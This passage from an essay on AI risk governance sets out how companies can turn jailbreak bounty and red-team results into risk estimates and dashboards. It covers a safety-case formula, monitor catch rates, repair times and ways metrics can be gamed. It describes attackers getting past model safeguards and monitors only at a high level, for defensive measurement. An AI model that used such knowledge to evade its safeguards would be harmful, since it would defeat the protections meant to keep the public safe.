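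Bounty results matter at a later stage, as evidence that the safeguards are good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates two arguments for releasing a model. A company can argue that the model can't do serious harm or, once it can, that the protections are sufficient. Jailbreak reports bear mostly on the second argument. In its report on ASL-3, one of its stricter standards of protection, Anthropic uses red teaming and the bounty this way, and promises to keep monitoring whether the safeguards are sufficient. That promise is weaker than an indicator unless the company also commits to a numerical threshold and an action to take when it is crossed.

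An incident can also lead a company to act. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking as reasons for strengthening safeguards. Only the evidence about Astra involved a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing another version of its framework.

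Companies' risk indicators can also be too vague or cover only their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for quantitative risk thresholds and another 0% for tracking outside changes, because its indicators covered only what the model could do. Outside changes matter for jailbreaks. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If an open-weight model becomes as capable as a company's own, the public can be in more danger even if all the company's indicators improve.

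### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The fullest published method for connecting jailbreaks to harm is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical company. It covers people with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with the model's help.

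1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would ask.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered by the protected model. The company records how much time each member spends and how many requests they get answered. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).
3. The company adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban red teamers, since they would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks, but it tells them when it would have. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.
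4. Experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they keep going, how much damage a success would do, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. They make the last estimate twice, for a world without the model and for one with an unprotected model.
5. The company calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk without any model. The difference is what the model adds.

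In this method, safeguards work by costing the attacker time. Expected damage per year is

$$R = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage per success, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time people invest, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The safeguards change only $p$:

$$p_{\text{protected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

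Here $r$ is the number of requests, $Q$ is the number the attacker would make per month without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time he needs to get past the safeguards for all $r$ requests. If the safeguards make one month's worth of requests take three months, he gets only as far in those three months as he would have in one month with the unprotected model.

The table applies this to invented numbers. The three columns on the right give the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attacker needs three times as long with the protected model.

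| Time the attacker will invest | Attempts per year | No model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10 | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.35 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

The unprotected model would add 2.75 successes per year, and the protected one adds 0.25. Suppose the red team then finds a better jailbreak that lets a user complete a month's worth of requests in only six weeks. The chances in the last column might rise to 0.5%, 3% and 7%. Expected successes would then total 1.9 per year, of which the model would add 1.55, about six times as many as before. The company would have to act if its limit were one additional success per year.

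Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching after release to keep the estimate current. The team could include bounty participants, and should look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as an attacker would. When the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the company has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Whether a month is short enough depends on how quickly attackers can use a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers need time to make progress even with full access. If a jailbreak allowed someone to do great harm within days, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

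### Weak points of the safety case

The result depends heavily on expert guesses. If there are ten times as many attempts as the experts think, the true risk is ten times the estimate. The estimated share of the added risk that the safeguards remove is more reliable, because $a$ and $D$ cancel out. In the table it is 91% whether 100 or 1,000 people make an attempt. But the company has to compare the total with its limit, so it can't avoid the guesses entirely. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and argue that it is generally better than no model. That seems right for detecting a sixfold rise in risk, but the parameters seem too uncertain to justify reporting the risk as 0.25.

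The method also assumes that a blocked attacker keeps sending the same requests in the same order, when a real one might switch to another company's model or a textbook. If the safeguards are very strong, this assumption can give an attacker a lower chance of success with the protected model than with no model, because he is assumed to keep sending prompts that don't work. For example, if the safeguards slowed his progress tenfold, six months of work would get him as far as 18 days with the unprotected model. His chance of success might then be 0.4%, though he could have reached 2% without any AI. The model would appear to prevent crimes, and this false benefit could hide the help it gives other attackers. A company can avoid the problem by using the higher of the two chances.

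Another doubtful assumption is that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. A technique that spreads on social media could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and many might start in the same week. The company could rerun the simulation with several times as many attempts and see whether it still has a month to respond.

The safety case also covers only novices. A well-paid specialist is probably better at jailbreaking than the average novice, so the red team's results should overestimate the risk from novices, but not necessarily the risk from professional criminals or governments. The argument is therefore more convincing for biology, where much of the worry concerns people without training, than for hacking. Hacking can also cause harm in many ways, which makes it hard to write a representative set of requests, and a few answers may be enough to do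 damage.

Even good specialists may not try hard. Clymer and colleagues warn that red teamers can get bored, or may own shares in the company and prefer not to delay a release. They suggest paying bonuses for successful attacks, hiring people with no financial interest in the release, and dropping red teamers who do much worse than the rest.

### An example dashboard

A company without the staff for a full safety case can still track a few indicators. The table lists five, with invented thresholds, for a hypothetical company with one model on the market. A real company should base its thresholds on what it knows about its attackers. "Serious" means level 3 (high) or above on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

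| Indicator | Formula | Source and schedule | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per universal jailbreak | Hours worked ÷ universal jailbreaks found | Hired specialists, every quarter | Below 100 | Limit the riskiest functions to vetted customers |
| Days from report to tested repair | Median for all confirmed jailbreaks, including open ones | Report records, every month | Above 14 | Move engineers from new features to repairs |
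| Open serious findings | Number of serious jailbreaks without a tested repair | Severity ratings, every week | Two at once, or one for a week | Switch off the affected function |
| Share of known attacks caught | Successful attacks the monitor caught ÷ all successful attacks in the test | Bounty conversations hidden in ordinary traffic, every quarter | Below 80% | Retrain the monitor and search stored traffic again |
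| Confirmed misuse per million conversations | Confirmed cases ÷ conversations × 1,000,000 | Monitoring and outside tips, every month | Twice the average of the past six months | Find out within a week whether misuse or detection has changed |

The head of product could own all five indicators, because he can switch functions off, but someone who doesn't report to him should calculate them. The EU Code and Campos and colleagues both separate these roles, so that the executive who monitors a risk doesn't run the business that creates it.

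The reliability of the first indicator depends on how many hours the specialists test. If they find nothing in 300 hours, the company can be 95% confident that a universal jailbreak takes them more than 100 hours on average. If they find one, they need about 470 hours of testing in total for the same confidence. A test of 50 hours can't show that the model is above the threshold, whatever the result. The average can also fall because the specialists have better tools, even if the safeguards haven't changed. An automated test is cheaper but can't replace the specialists, because prepared attacks don't adapt to the model's answers.

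Repair times look much too good if the company leaves out the jailbreaks it hasn't repaired. Suppose it has ten confirmed jailbreaks. It repaired four of them in 2, 3, 4 and 5 days, and the other six are still open after 60 days. The median for the repaired ones is 3.5 days, but for all ten it is more than 60. The company also needs a strict definition of a repair. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving variations of each jailbreak to several red teamers, which is one way to test how well repairs hold.

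The number of open serious findings can be zero because nobody looked, so the dashboard should show the hours of testing next to it. The number may also fall without any repairs if a finding is rated less serious because other tools now offer the same capabilities.

The main problem with testing the monitor on a small number of cases is false alarms. Suppose the monitor's true catch rate is 85% and the company tests it on 40 new cases each quarter. The result will fall below 80% by chance in about one quarter out of seven. The company could wait for two bad quarters in a row before responding, which would happen by chance in only about one in 54 pairs of quarters, but this would delay its response to a real failure by three months. Testing more cases is better if the bounty can supply them.

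Misuse per million conversations falls whenever harmless use grows. If 20 attackers use the model in a month with 50 million conversations, the rate is 0.4. If use doubles and the same 20 attackers remain, the rate falls to 0.2, but their victims are no better off. The company should therefore also track the total number of cases.

The misuse rate should also be read together with the monitor's catch rate. Suppose confirmed misuse falls from 0.4 to 0.3 per million, but the share of attacks caught falls from 80% to 50%. Dividing confirmed misuse by the share caught gives an estimate of 0.5 per million before and 0.6 after, so misuse has probably risen even though the confirmed rate fell.

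### When finds triple and the rate falls

In another invented case, testers find 20 jailbreaks in 100 hours of work in the first quarter and 60 in 400 hours in the second. The number found per hour falls from 0.20 to 0.15. A newspaper would probably report that jailbreaks had tripled, and the company could report just as accurately that the hourly rate had fallen by 25%.

The company's version is better, but it doesn't show that the safeguards improved. The numbers are so small that the true change could be anything from a fall of about 55% to a rise of about 24%.

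A different mix of testers could also explain the whole fall. Suppose experts find 0.24 jailbreaks per hour and beginners 0.04, in both quarters.

| | Expert hours | Beginner hours | Finds | Finds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Second quarter | 220 | 180 | 60 | 0.15 |

The average fell because experts did 80% of the work in the first quarter and 55% in the second, not because either group found the model harder to break. A company that records each group's hours separately would see this.

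Testers also tend to find the easy jailbreaks first. If the company doesn't fix those or count them again, the number of new jailbreaks found per hour will fall as testing continues, even though attackers can still use the old ones. To compare two quarters fairly, the company should have equally skilled groups spend the same number of hours on each version of the model, and count every jailbreak that works, including those already reported.

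The company still has 60 jailbreaks to assess and fix, and a lower rate would be a poor reason to delay that work.

### How numbers improve when the model doesn't

A company can make most of these numbers look better without making the model any safer. The table lists some ways to do this and how an outsider could notice each one.

| What the company does | What improves | How an outsider could notice |
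|---|---|---|
| Removes hacking from the bounty | Number of finds | The scope published with each result |
| Cuts the prizes | Number of finds | Fewer hours from experienced participants |
| Makes the reporting form longer or harder to find | Number of reports | Test reports that never reach the records |
| Fills the test with beginners | Hours per find | Hours listed separately by experience |
| Rates serious jailbreaks as minor | Open serious findings | A second rating of a random sample |
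| Calls a jailbreak repaired once the original wording fails | Days to repair | A retest with new wordings |

A company can make its bounty results misleading without intending to. It may narrow the bounty to make answers easier to grade, as Anthropic did, or cut rewards to save money. Either change could reduce the number of jailbreaks found even if the model is no safer.

When a company changes its program's scope or rules, it can run the old and new versions side by side for one quarter. If the old version produces 12 finds and the new one produces 4, readers will know that the change accounts for the drop. Without the overlap, they can't tell whether the change or something else caused it.

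Secret tests help for the same reason as secret bounty questions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that FAR.AI held some attacks back. An auditor could test the reporting channel by submitting ten working jailbreaks under different names and checking how many appear in the company's records. If only six do, the company is probably losing a large share of the real reports too.

Managers need a reason to want accurate numbers. Campos and colleagues warn that when people at each level are rewarded for good news, senior managers may learn only a small fraction of what they need to know about risks. A bonus for keeping the number of jailbreak reports low would make this worse. Rewarding quick repairs and accurate records, and letting an auditor check both, would be safer.

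Governments can create the same problem if they punish the company with the most reported jailbreaks, because companies will learn to search less. Regulators should instead ask how thoroughly each company searched and what it did about the results, and treat a very low count as a warning sign if the company did little testing.

### What outsiders need to see

To check a company's claims, an outsider needs at least the scope of the test, the number of participants, the hours they worked, everything they found, and how long the fixes took. Each result also needs a date and a model version. Companies have published this information very unevenly.

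| Programme | What outsiders can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier tests, published in 2025 and 2026 | Scope, effort and finds | Days to repair a jailbreak of a live product |
| Anthropic's standing bounty | Scope and top reward | Participants, hours, finds and repair times |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Scope and top reward | Participants, hours, finds and repair times |

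Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI, but mostly about separate tests of its classifiers. Results from its standing bounty would be more useful to outsiders because the bounty covers the live system. Anthropic says the bounty is partly meant to assess its safeguards continuously, and it could release quarterly totals without asking participants for permission.

Time to repair is the hardest figure to find. The closest example is the Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5, which took at most about three weeks to repair. That period also included negotiations with the government, and it is weak evidence of how quickly the company repairs jailbreaks that officials don't know about.

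The EU Code should give the regulator more information than the public has. Under the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, companies must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also give some independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't block them from publishing for more than 30 business days. These evaluators could calculate and publish the expert hours per universal jailbreak to check the company's own figure.

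A company has a good reason to delay publishing the number of serious jailbreaks it has not yet fixed. If it announces that there are two, attackers learn that a search is likely to succeed. It could give the number to the regulator immediately and publish it after the fixes, with the dates on which it received each report and finished each fix.
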